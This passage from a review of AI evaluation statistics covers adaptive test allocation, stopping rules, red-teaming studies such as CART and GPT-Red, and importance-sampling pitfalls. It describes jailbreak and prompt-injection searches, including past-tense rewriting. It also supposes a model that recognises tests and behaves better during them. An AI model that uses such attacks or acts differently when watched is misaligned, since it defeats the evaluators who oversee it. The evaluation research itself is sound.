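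Equal allocation did almost as well as TS-Neyman, and far better than the two rules that relied on estimated variances. In cases like this one, an evaluator who doesn't want to use posterior draws therefore loses little by not adapting. The allocation matters more in the four-region example, but mostly because the regions differ in severity, which the evaluator knows before testing.

A larger pilot can make the greedy rule work well when even the first few results differ. On simulated scores drawn from a uniform distribution, the rule's error was 2.96 times the ideal with two pilot tests per stratum, 1.02 times with five and almost exactly the ideal with ten. Two such scores are almost never equal, so five tests are enough for a rough estimate of the variance. But with pass-or-fail tests in region C, five pilot tests would all pass 90% of the time and show no variation.

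Even the best allocation for estimating the overall average gives few tests to strata that are small or whose results vary little, and these strata may matter for safety or fairness. Morikawa and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to set a minimum number of tests for every stratum and to report how many each one received.

### A second round that keeps the estimate unbiased

TS-Neyman needs each result before it can choose the next test, which is slow when a run takes hours. Its estimate can also be biased, because the number of tests in a region depends on earlier results there. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the bias and much of the waiting by reallocating the budget only once.

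They consider benchmarks in which a model answers every question several times, and they treat each question as a region of its own. The pilot runs all questions equally often. The remaining runs go mainly to questions on which the model seems least consistent, but every question gets at least one. The evaluator then combines the two rounds as

w × (pilot average) + (1 − w) × (average of the new runs),

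with w fixed before testing.

Suppose w is 0.2 in region C. After a clean pilot, the new tests still fail 2% of the time on average, so the combined estimate averages 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%. When the pilot contains at least one failure, its failure rate averages 3.6%, and the combined estimate averages 2.3%. Clean pilots occur 45% of the time, so the overall average is exactly 2%.

A single average over all of a region's tests would be biased, because it would weight the pilot by its share of those tests, and that share depends on what the pilot found. The second average must also use only new tests, since reusing pilot results in it would bring the bias back.

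An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If C got only one new test, the second average would be either 0% or 100%. The evaluator therefore still needs a reasonable estimate of the variance after a clean pilot, and Shen and colleagues get one by pooling information across questions. If the model answers a question correctly S times in m pilot runs, the estimated variance is

(κξ + S)(κ(1 − ξ) + m − S) / ((κ + m)(κ + m + 1)).

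This formula adds κ imaginary runs to each question and counts a share ξ of them as correct. The pilot results on all the questions together determine which values of κ and ξ are plausible, and the method averages over those values.

With four pilot runs, ξ = 0.5 and κ = 2, a question that the model always got right gets 75% as many new runs as one that it got right twice. κ is smaller when most questions in the pilot are either very easy or very hard for the model. With κ = 0.2, the always-right question gets 30% as many runs, but never zero.

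The researchers collected 1,024 answers from each of six Qwen models to each of 1,418 problems in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, about 8.7 million in all. They used these to simulate evaluations of 107 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the average variance as a percentage of the variance under equal allocation:

| Average runs per question | Variance taken directly from the pilot | Same imaginary runs for every benchmark | Pooling across questions | True variances known |
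|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 92.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 39.9 |
| 32 | 91.9 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 39.5 |
| 64 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 39.3 |

Pooling reduced the variance by between 12.8% and 33.6%, while an evaluator who knew the true variances could have reduced it by about 60%. Equal allocation would have needed about 107 runs per question on average to match pooling at 64 runs.

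Most of the gain came from avoiding variance estimates of zero. Adding the same imaginary runs everywhere did nearly as well as pooling, although the researchers chose the number of imaginary runs after seeing which worked best, which a real evaluator could not do. They also used hindsight to choose the pilot size for the rule that used the pilot's variances directly. On benchmarks with 100 questions and 64 runs per question, a pilot of 55 runs worked best. A shorter pilot would have produced false estimates of zero variance for too many questions, but a long one left little budget to reallocate.

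*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) addresses the related problem of how many times to ask an AI judge to score each answer when its scores vary. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper's method avoids false zeros by using an upper confidence limit for each variance instead of the estimate.

Pooling was worse than equal allocation for only one combination of model and benchmark, by at most 2.4%. In that combination, 96 of the 100 questions had success rates below 20% or above 80%, and a short pilot could not show which questions varied most. Shen and colleagues also adapted TS-Neyman to pass-or-fail results. Its error was 0.8 to 2 percentage points higher than their own method's on the table's scale, even with its settings chosen after the results were known.

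Waiting for the pilot to finish leaves computers idle. At 8 runs per question, the two-round design took 34% longer than equal allocation. The researchers reduced this to 11% by starting some second-round runs early, based on partial pilot results, and discarding any that were not in the final allocation. They numbered each run in advance so that an answer that finished quickly could not replace a slower one. Otherwise, the estimate would be biased towards short questions or answers.

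At 8 runs per question, equal allocation was still faster than the adaptive design, even after adding enough runs to get nearly the same precision. At 64 runs, the adaptive design took 7% longer than ordinary equal allocation, while equal allocation with the extra runs took 43% longer. These times exclude grading, which could change the comparison if people do it.

### When to stop

Evaluators can also save tests by stopping early in regions where the estimate is already precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI software that applies this idea. It checks each task separately across repeated runs, and also checks groups of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark.

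Its main rule ends testing when the credible interval is narrow enough, which in the experiments meant at most 5 percentage points wide. Under the statistical model, this interval contains the true value with a set probability, 97% by default. A second rule ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the evaluation uses its full budget.

The experiments covered three ways of scoring (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores), each at low, medium and high performance. Every evaluation had about 200 tasks with ten runs each. Pilditch ran them all to the end and compared the full results with those available at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of runs, and the average score would have changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was 0.022. Pass-or-fail tests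 saved less on average than continuous scores because each result carries less information.

These savings depend on how much testing the evaluator planned, because an evaluation with ten runs per task has more to cut than one with a single run. AISI recommends first applying the software to a finished evaluation, then running it in the background of a new one, and only then letting it stop tests.

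When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires the interval to be one-fifth as wide as usual before it stops, so a limit of 5 percentage points becomes 1 point. This is meant to avoid missing rare successes. The safeguard did not activate in any of the nine settings because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on 2,000 simulated results with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued to 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%.

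That test activated the safeguard at any success rate below 10%. With the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would be too high to activate it, so the software might still stop far too early. An evaluator who expects rare successes should both raise the threshold and choose a narrow interval.

The safeguard also applies only to low scores. If an evaluator scores safe answers as successes, a model that misbehaves once in 200 runs has a success rate of 99.5%, and optstop treats it as an easy case. To get the protection, the evaluator has to score the harmful behaviour as the success.

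Even then, the default limits allow only modest claims about safety. Under a simple model that treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing, a 97% interval narrows to 5 percentage points after 68 clean tests and to 1 point after 348. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, so an evaluator who wants to make that claim needs a limit of 0.1 percentage points and a budget for that many tests.

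The stated probability may also be too optimistic. In one simulation of the model that optstop uses for pass-or-fail results, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time.

Stopping rules like these reduce the number of runs but leave each run at full length, so they do not hide an agent's capabilities the way a low token limit can.

### Finding failures

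Finding failures requires a different rule for reallocating tests than estimating a failure rate does. A scenario that fails every time has no variance, so after a few runs, repeating it adds almost nothing to the estimate. But if the goal is to record as many serious failures as possible, that scenario is the best one to run again.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used this goal in their study of an airline's customer-service agent. Their method draws a failure probability for each scenario from its posterior, multiplies it by the scenario's severity, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It also predicts failures from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment. The prediction counts as much as two runs of the scenario, so test results soon outweigh it.

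The test replayed 824 recorded runs of 70 scenarios. With a budget of 50 runs, the method found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a perfect choice of runs would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its budget on scenarios that never failed in the recordings, compared with 34% under equal allocation. Predictions from the scenarios' features helped mainly at the start. Without them, the method reached 82% at 50 runs, but both versions reached about 90% at 300 runs.

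Equal allocation caught up as the budget grew, reaching 81% at 700 runs, because by then either method had to run most of the recordings. The comparison also counts every repeat of the same failure, although a developer learns little from seeing an agent make the same booking error for the tenth time. A method that maximises this count may therefore find fewer different problems than its score suggests.

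Broadwater and Broadwater instead looked for prompts that had not yet failed. Of their 5,694 prompts, 4,923 passed their first five runs on Qwen 2.5 7B, but 790 of these failed at least once in a separate round of 150 runs per prompt.

Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the first round to predict which clean prompts had undetected failures. The model used the wording of each prompt and a numerical representation of its meaning. They scored each prompt with a version of the model trained without any prompts from the same category. They then ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk and checked the ranking against the results of the larger round.

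The 10% of clean prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%. A random 10% would contain about 79. Running the 493 highest-risk prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 runs, compared with about 738,000 for all the clean prompts. On a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, failures were rarer and the ranking was less useful: the top 10% contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

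A simpler method worked almost as well as the trained model on Qwen. Ranking clean prompts by similarity to prompts that had already failed found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.5 times for the trained model. Choosing the longest prompts was unreliable, since it was better than random selection on Gemma but worse on Qwen.

About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low predicted risk doesn't mean a prompt is safe. Some of the 790 may also be grading mistakes. In a sample of 200 responses, a human grader disagreed with about one in five of the automatic judge's failure labels, and one wrong label in 150 runs is enough to count a prompt as a hidden failure. The researchers also tried the ranking on the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, but found too few hidden failures for a firm result (2 to 21, depending on the model's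 safety instructions and the definition of failure). Both sets of prompts come from benchmarks, so the results don't establish how well the ranking would work on real traffic.

### Older methods from autonomous vehicles

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft have used adaptive methods for years because realistic simulations are expensive. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that the developers of an autonomous cargo aircraft used to support its certification. They used it to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach in a flight simulator.

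The method fits a surrogate model that predicts the probability of failure at every combination of distance and angle, and the uncertainty of each prediction. In every round, it chooses three new tests. The first is where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, the second is near the boundary between predicted passes and failures, and the third is drawn at random from the predicted failures, with more likely flight conditions drawn more often. The first two choices initially favour likely conditions, but this preference fades so that later tests also cover unusual ones. The method then refits the surrogate with the new results and repeats.

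For systems that always respond the same way to the same input, the final estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions at 250,000 points on a 500-by-500 grid. This takes far less computation than simulating every point, but if the surrogate has missed an area where the system fails, the estimate counts that area as safe.

The approach is much easier when the input is two measurements than when it is text. A grid with 500 values in each of ten dimensions would have about 10^27 points, and Broadwater and Broadwater used 1,024 numbers to represent the meaning of a prompt. A surrogate for a language model can still help rank or group prompts, but no realistic number of tests could check its predictions across the whole space.

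## Risk-prioritised red-teaming: searching for failures

In sampling methods, the evaluator chooses tests by a known rule and can therefore estimate the failure rate in real use from the results. Red-teamers instead choose inputs they expect to make the system fail. They produce a list of failures for developers to fix, and what they find depends heavily on which risks they examine first and how long they spend on each.

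### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

A red-teamer typically writes a prompt, reads the answer, and rewrites the prompt if it didn't work. Nobody knows how likely this process was to produce the final prompt, or how often users would type it, so the evaluator can't calculate an importance weight. If 60 of 200 attempts succeed, the 30% success rate applies only to that team's attempts, and a more skilled team could get a much higher rate from the same system.

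In *CART*, a study of automated red-teaming at Microsoft, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how much the failure rate found depends on the attacking model. They had seven language models write attacks and the same seven judge the answers, and tried all 49 pairings on one target, Kimi K2.6. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. When they sent the target a fixed set of prompts instead, the rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge. The choice of attacking model accounted for 74% of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of judge for 6%. The rest came from interactions between particular attackers and judges.

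Longer runs made each figure more stable, but the judges still disagreed. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the average rate across judges rose only from 57.73% to 57.83% between the 225th and 285th tests, but individual judges' rates still ranged from 27.7% to 77%. Each judge's verdicts also influenced the later attacks, so the judges were soon grading different conversations.

A reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist. The 3/n limit for clean runs does not apply, because red-teamers don't choose their attempts at random. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and their access to tools, so a reader needs those details to interpret a clean result.

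For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, most of them PhD students. Twenty described red-teaming as a search through a vast space of prompts, judged by its success rate, how much of the space it covers, and how varied the prompts are. Nineteen worked only on single exchanges, which can't reveal failures that develop over a long conversation.

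### How developers direct the search

Developers must decide which risk areas deserve a dedicated search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and separately describes feedback on real use from nearly 200 early-access partners. Putting those two areas first makes sense if the ranking is by severity, since most people use the model for other things.

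A company may also rank risks only implicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one policy 25% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The policy implicitly put severe harms first, but did not indicate that the company had scored its risk scenarios for severity or probability. The company also credited expert red-teamers with early insights into new dangers, but did not explain how these would change its risk model.

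Human testers and automated search can serve different purposes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had experts and external testers try a variety of approaches. It also used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Concentrating so much effort on one kind of failure is reasonable because one universal jailbreak can expose every input region that the safeguards protect.

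Teams also need a rule for when to stop probing a weakness. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red discards attacks that fail and puts more effort into those that work.

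In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) collected examples to train an attacking model for AI agents. They instead gave each test case up to three attempts and dropped it as soon as one succeeded. Moving on after a success leaves more of the budget for finding other weaknesses, but reveals less about how serious and reliable the first one is. Zhou and colleagues also spread their effort from the start by listing specific outcomes within each risk area, such as leaking a password or a social security number. This gave them about 2.5 times as much variety in outcomes as the methods they compared it with.

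After a failure is fixed, the red team needs to test again. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, changes its safeguards and retests. It also planned to keep automated red-teaming running throughout GPT-5.6's deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. A model could pass the first test by learning to resist only those old attacks, so passing the new rounds is better evidence that it has become more robust.

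### Where the next test should go

Suppose that the first failure found in a region is worth that region's severity, s, and that later failures there are worth nothing. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The evaluator then wants to maximise the sum over regions of

s × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

One more test adds

s × p × (1 − p)^n,

because it is useful only if the first n tests all passed and this one fails. The best plan is to give each test to the region where this value is currently largest. For the 2,000 tests in the four-region example, the result is:

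| Region | Value of the first test (s × p) | Tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.001 | 931 | 61% |
| B: security-related coding | 0.1 | 551 | 99.6% |
| C: biology and chemistry | 2 | 422 | 99.98% |
| D: long autonomous tasks | 10 | 96 | 99.996% |

Region D gets the first 16 tests. By then, there is an 81% chance that the evaluator has found a failure there, so the value of another test has fallen from 10 to 1.9, just below the value of a first test in C. Region B gets its first test only after about 190 tests, and region A after more than 900. A still ends up with the most tests, because by that point the evaluator has almost certainly found failures everywhere else, and failures in A are hard to find.

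If the evaluator is unsure of a region's failure probability p, a search that finds no failures also makes the region less promising. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After 30 tests without a failure, the chance that p is 10% falls from 50% to about 4%, and the expected failure probability falls from 5% to 0.5%.

The choice of rule matters most when the budget is small. The table shows the expected total severity of the regions where the evaluator finds a failure, out of a possible 211:

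| Allocation | 100 tests | 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 4.8 | 81.4 |
| Equal | 134.7 | 210.3 |
| Discovery rule | 171.5 | 210.5 |

With 2,000 tests, an evaluator who knows nothing about severity or failure probability can do almost as well by testing every region equally. Testing in proportion to use still does badly because it gives region D only two tests.

The discovery rule does not weight regions by usage share, which suits a search for rare disasters. An evaluator who cares more about failures that many users will encounter can multiply each region's value by its usage share. This allocates about 1,360 tests to A, 350 to B, 250 to C and 36 to D.

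The rule also assumes that one failure per region is enough. If a region contains several unrelated weaknesses, the evaluator should split it and treat each part as a separate region. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury instead count every failure. If the failure probabilities were known, their rule would run all 2,000 tests in region D and find about 200 failures there, but none anywhere else. They warn against treating a scenario as safe because it received few tests.

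In red-teaming, p is the chance that one attempt by this team succeeds, so it depends on the team's skill as well as the system. As with paraphrased test prompts, 50 versions of one idea count as far fewer than 50 independent attempts.

### Steering by category and past results

Automated red-teaming can update these estimates after every test. Zhang and colleagues' system, CART (closed-loop adaptive red-teaming), has one model write an attack and another judge the target's response, then uses the result to choose the next risk category. The attack-scheduling and hidden-failure studies described earlier divide effort more finely, among attack methods and individual prompts.

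CART first tests each of its 12 default categories once. It then chooses categories by Thompson sampling, the random-draw technique described under adaptive testing, starting each category with one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass. The failure probability drawn for a category with 10 failures in 20 tests is usually near 50%, while the one drawn for a category with no failures in 10 tests is below 24% about 95% of the time, so CART rarely chooses the second category over the first.

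In one run of 99 tests, the first pass of 12 found no failures. The 13th test found one in the cascading hallucination category, in which a model accepts a false statement and builds reasoning on it. Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

This way of choosing categories counts failures but ignores their severity, and it does not lower a category's priority once the team has found plenty of failures there. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents, one category, malicious tool registration, dominated both the budget and the failures found. To avoid repeating one successful attack, CART requires each new attack to differ from earlier ones in features such as language, format or the user's role. It shows the attacking model short descriptions of the 12 most recent attacks and the five with the highest risk scores, so an older attack can reappear once it drops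 off both lists.

CART found a higher failure rate than a fixed set of prompts for every target where the researchers had both results. But CART rewrites its prompts, while the comparison used the originals unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from how CART allocated the budget. The researchers also caution that they did not establish statistical significance. The choice of attacking model mattered a lot in their 49 runs, so a team with a weak attacker may gain more by replacing it than by allocating the budget better.

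### When targeting finds fewer faults than chance

Software engineers have long debated whether targeted testing works better than random testing. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into regions and tests each region. In random testing, the tester draws from all inputs without regard to region. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports that a 1979 textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while a 1978 textbook recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos ran simulations and found partition testing only slightly better. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) reached a similar result and called it counterintuitive.

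Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined when partition testing works better than random testing and when it works worse. If region i has failure probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, the chance that every test passes is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ over all regions. If the tester instead draws n inputs at random from the whole input space, the chance is (1 − p)^n, where p is the program's overall failure probability. Partition testing does well when one region contains many failures and gets enough tests. It can do much worse than random testing if most of the tests go to regions with few failures.

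For example, suppose that a tester suspects a region containing 10% of all inputs. The program fails on 0.9% of inputs overall, and all the failures are either in the suspected region, where 9% of inputs then fail, or in the rest, where 1% fail. With 100 tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

| Allocation | Failures in the suspected region | Failures in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all inputs | 59.5% | 59.5% |
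| In proportion to size (10 and 90) | 61.1% | 59.5% |
| Equal (50 and 50) | 99.1% | 39.5% |
| Heavily targeted (90 and 10) | over 99.9% | 9.6% |

A tester who concentrates on the wrong region is about one-sixth as likely to find a failure as one who picks inputs at random.

Chen and Yu (1994) extended this analysis in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, and their work led to a rule called proportional sampling. If each region gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. This is because the chance that all n tests pass under proportional sampling is the weighted geometric mean of the regions' pass rates, raised to the power n. Under random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean raised to the same power, and a geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic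 mean.

Chen and Yu later proved that only proportional sampling has this guarantee for every program. Any other allocation gives some region less than its proportional share, and the failures may be in that region. The benefit of proportional sampling is usually small. Chen and colleagues report that, in experiments with faults planted in published programs, one version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

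The guarantee is useful to a tester who has no idea where the failures are. Chen and colleagues never claimed that their allocation was the best, and they say others may be better for a tester who knows something about where the failures are. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defended the usefulness of partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*. Even weak evidence can justify some targeting. If the tester in the table thinks the two possible locations are equally likely, equal allocation finds a failure 69% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a random draw and 55% for heavy targeting.

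This debate mostly treated all inputs as equally likely and all failures as equally bad. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent to a region's size is its usage share. Allocating the 2,000 tests in proportion to use gives a 99% chance of finding some failure, but only a 19% chance of finding one in region D. Chen and colleagues also describe a 1993 result that accounts for severity. If every test passes, allocating tests in proportion to usage share times severity gives the lowest upper limit on the expected harm from failures. The same allocation suited an evaluator who could not estimate the failure probabilities.

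### Rare failures and attackers who search

An evaluator can also try to predict rare failures from an ordinary sample of queries. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability p that a query produces a particular harmful answer, even if the model has never given that answer in a test. For most of their experiments, they calculated p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. They then used the highest values of p in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest value in a much larger sample.

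The forecast converts each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p). Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the linear trend continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, and the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of about 1.7%.

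Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries, instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

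A red team can use the same forecasts to divide its budget between the models it uses to search for dangerous queries. The researchers compared a cheap model with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query, and predicted which would find the more dangerous query for the same money. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always predicting the more common winner. When the two results differed more than a hundredfold, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

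Jones and colleagues argue that a search for the worst possible input can mislead. It can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and it can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of attack or gets stuck on a poor solution. They avoid the first problem by forecasting from queries like those in real use. But they assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

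For misuse, this is a serious limitation, because attackers search too. A strange string of characters that makes a model explain how to build a weapon might never appear in a trillion ordinary messages. But if an attacker can find it with a week of automated search and post it online, others can copy it the same day, however rare it was before. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to find a failure, which a red team can measure at least roughly. For accidents, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, the frequency of a failure in ordinary use is still the right measure, so a failure that only an elaborate search can find deserves little weight.

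Rare failures matter more when attackers search for them, but those searches don't help a red team find the failures it has missed. A red team searches for a limited time with the methods it knows, while many attackers can keep trying different ideas for as long as the system is available. Some successful attacks also take very little effort. For example, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, a method mentioned in the first section, requires no computing power.

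## How a wrong prior biases estimates of misbehaviour

The evaluator's prior determines how many tests each region gets, which inputs the evaluator thinks of testing, and the usage shares and severities used to convert failure rates into an estimate of harm. As with stratified sampling, a bad allocation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided every region gets some tests. Most other mistakes in the prior do bias the estimate, and the evaluator usually can't detect this from the test results.

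### Errors that only cost precision

An evaluator who believes region D fails 0.1% of the time instead of 10% gives it 17 tests instead of 148, as calculated earlier. The estimate of harm still averages 0.0569, but its variance rises by about half and its standard error from 0.0090 to 0.0111. With a correct prior, the evaluator could have reached the same precision with about 1,320 tests instead of 2,000.

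An equally large error in the other direction can raise the variance by about as much. If the evaluator believes that ordinary use fails 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, region A gets 836 tests instead of 141, and the variance again rises by about half.

There is also a limit to how much damage such errors can do. If failures are rare and every guessed failure probability is within a factor f of the truth, the variance under Neyman allocation is at most

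(f + 2 + 1/f)/4

times the lowest possible value. This follows from Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about weighted averages. Guesses within a factor of two raise the variance by at most 12.5%, and guesses within a factor of ten at most triple it. The worst case requires the evaluator to overestimate some regions by the full factor and underestimate others by the same factor, with half of the total weight on each side.

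The reported error bar is less dependable. With 17 tests in D, there is a one-in-six chance that all of them pass, in which case the evaluator estimates both D's harm and its variance as zero. The overall estimate averages 0.0469 in those rounds and 0.0589 in the others. The reported standard error in the all-pass rounds is about 0.008, which is smaller than the true standard error under the best possible allocation.

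The table compares this error with five others in the four-region example. Each row assumes that everything else is right.

| Mistake | Average estimate of harm | True harm | Do more tests help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's failure probability guessed 100 times too low | 0.0569 | 0.0569 | Yes |
| D left out of the tests | 0.0469 | 0.0569 | No |
| A kind of input missing from every region | 0.0569 | 0.0819 | No |
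| D's usage share rises from 0.1% to 1% after release | 0.0569 | 0.1469 | No |
| The mix of requests within C changes after release | 0.0569 | 0.0930 | No |
| The model recognises most tests in C and behaves better | 0.0295 | 0.0569 | No |

### Regions and inputs that nobody tests

An evaluator who is sure that long autonomous tasks are safe may leave out region D and divide the 2,000 tests among the other three. The estimate is 18% too low on average, but its standard error falls to 0.0084 because the evaluator no longer counts uncertainty about D. A 95% interval contains the true harm only about 78% of the time. With 8,000 tests, that falls to about a third of the time, because the larger budget narrows the interval around the wrong value. An adaptive rule that stops testing a region after a pilot finds no misbehaviour there causes the same error.

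Leaving D out can still look sensible when the budget is small. Testing D n times adds 0.0009/n to the variance of the estimate, while leaving it out adds a squared bias of 0.0001, so the typical error is larger with one to eight tests in D than with none. But an evaluator needs to know D's failure probability to make this comparison, and one who knew it would not have left D out.

A kind of input can also be missing because nobody thought of it. Suppose the evaluator drew up the regions from typed messages, but 0.5% of real use is uploaded files, which the evaluator counted in region A. The model fails on 5% of these files, with a severity of 100, so they add 0.025 to the harm per use and the true total is 0.0819. The table of regions still looks complete because the files' share of use is included in region A and the shares add up to 1.

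If the evaluator writes the prompts for region A, this gap makes the estimate too low, because none of the prompts will be an uploaded file. If the evaluator instead draws inputs at random from usage logs that include the files, the files will appear in the tests as often as in real use. The estimate is then unbiased, provided that the grader scores the severity of each failure separately, but it is imprecise because 141 tests in region A would contain fewer than one such file on average.

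A list of past incidents is an incomplete guide to what the regions should cover. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that incident databases mostly capture highly visible events, and recommends calculating how much unreported ones could change the estimates. Suppose a database contains 100 incidents, 60 of them in region C, and another 100 went unreported. Region C's true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the unreported incidents were in C, to 80%, if all of them were. This range widens as more incidents go unreported.

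### A proposal that misses a failure region

Importance sampling can produce a similar error even when the proposal covers every input. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The input is a number X drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The evaluator knows only about the upper failure region and draws tests from a bell curve centred on γ.

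Their Theorem 2 shows that as γ grows and failures become rarer, the true variance grows exponentially relative to the square of the failure probability. But unless the number of tests also grows exponentially, the estimate will very probably be close to the probability of the upper region alone. The relative variance that the evaluator calculates from the results will very probably grow only slowly, so the evaluator sees a stable estimate with a small error bar.

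For example, let the system fail above 3 or below −2.4. The upper region has a probability of 0.00135 and the lower one 0.00820, so the true failure probability is 0.00955. With 2,000 tests, three designs give these results:

| Tests drawn from | Typical estimate | Typical reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.0095 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| A bell curve around 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00006 | 1.7 |
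| Half around 3, half around −2.4 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The proposal centred on 3 typically gives an estimate about seven times too low, with an error bar of about 4% of the estimate. This happens because it rarely draws the tests with the largest importance weights. A test at x has a weight of e^(−3x + 4.5), which is 0.011 at 3 but about 120,000 at −2.4. Each draw has about a one in 30 million chance of falling below −2.4, so roughly one round in 15,000 includes such a draw. In that round the estimate jumps to at least 60, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

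These absurd rounds make the estimate formally unbiased. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, a longer version of the work, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out that the systematic underestimate occurs even though importance sampling guarantees an unbiased estimator.

Estimates can also be too low when a standard algorithm chooses the proposal. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method, which shifts a proposal towards failures in several steps, on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions. When they restricted the proposal to a single bell curve, the method found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Estimates from a method that repeatedly copies the samples closest to failure were 30% to 40% too low. A proposal made of two bell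 curves worked well, but choosing it required knowing that one would not be enough.

Arief and colleagues therefore aim for a safe upper bound instead of an exact estimate. Their *relaxed efficiency certificate* requires that there be at most a probability δ of the estimate falling below the true probability μ by more than a chosen fraction ε. It also requires that the number of tests needed grow no faster than a power of log(1/μ), whereas with plain sampling it grows in proportion to 1/μ.

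In the method's first stage, the evaluator tests a sample of inputs and trains a neural network to separate failures from passes, then adjusts the threshold until the network labels an input safe only if a passed test proves it safe. Every other input counts as a failure, so the predicted failure region is at least as large as the real one. In the second stage, an optimisation program finds the most likely input in each part of the predicted region, and the evaluator draws test inputs from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points. The resulting estimate may be too high, but the method should not miss a failure region.

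A passing test can prove other inputs safe only under an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if an input causes a failure, any input at least as extreme in every dimension also causes one. Under this assumption, if a self-driving car avoids a crash when the car in front brakes hard, it also avoids one when that car brakes gently. The proof also requires a known input distribution, which the first paper assumes is normal. The longer version extends the result to other distributions in which extreme values are rare enough.

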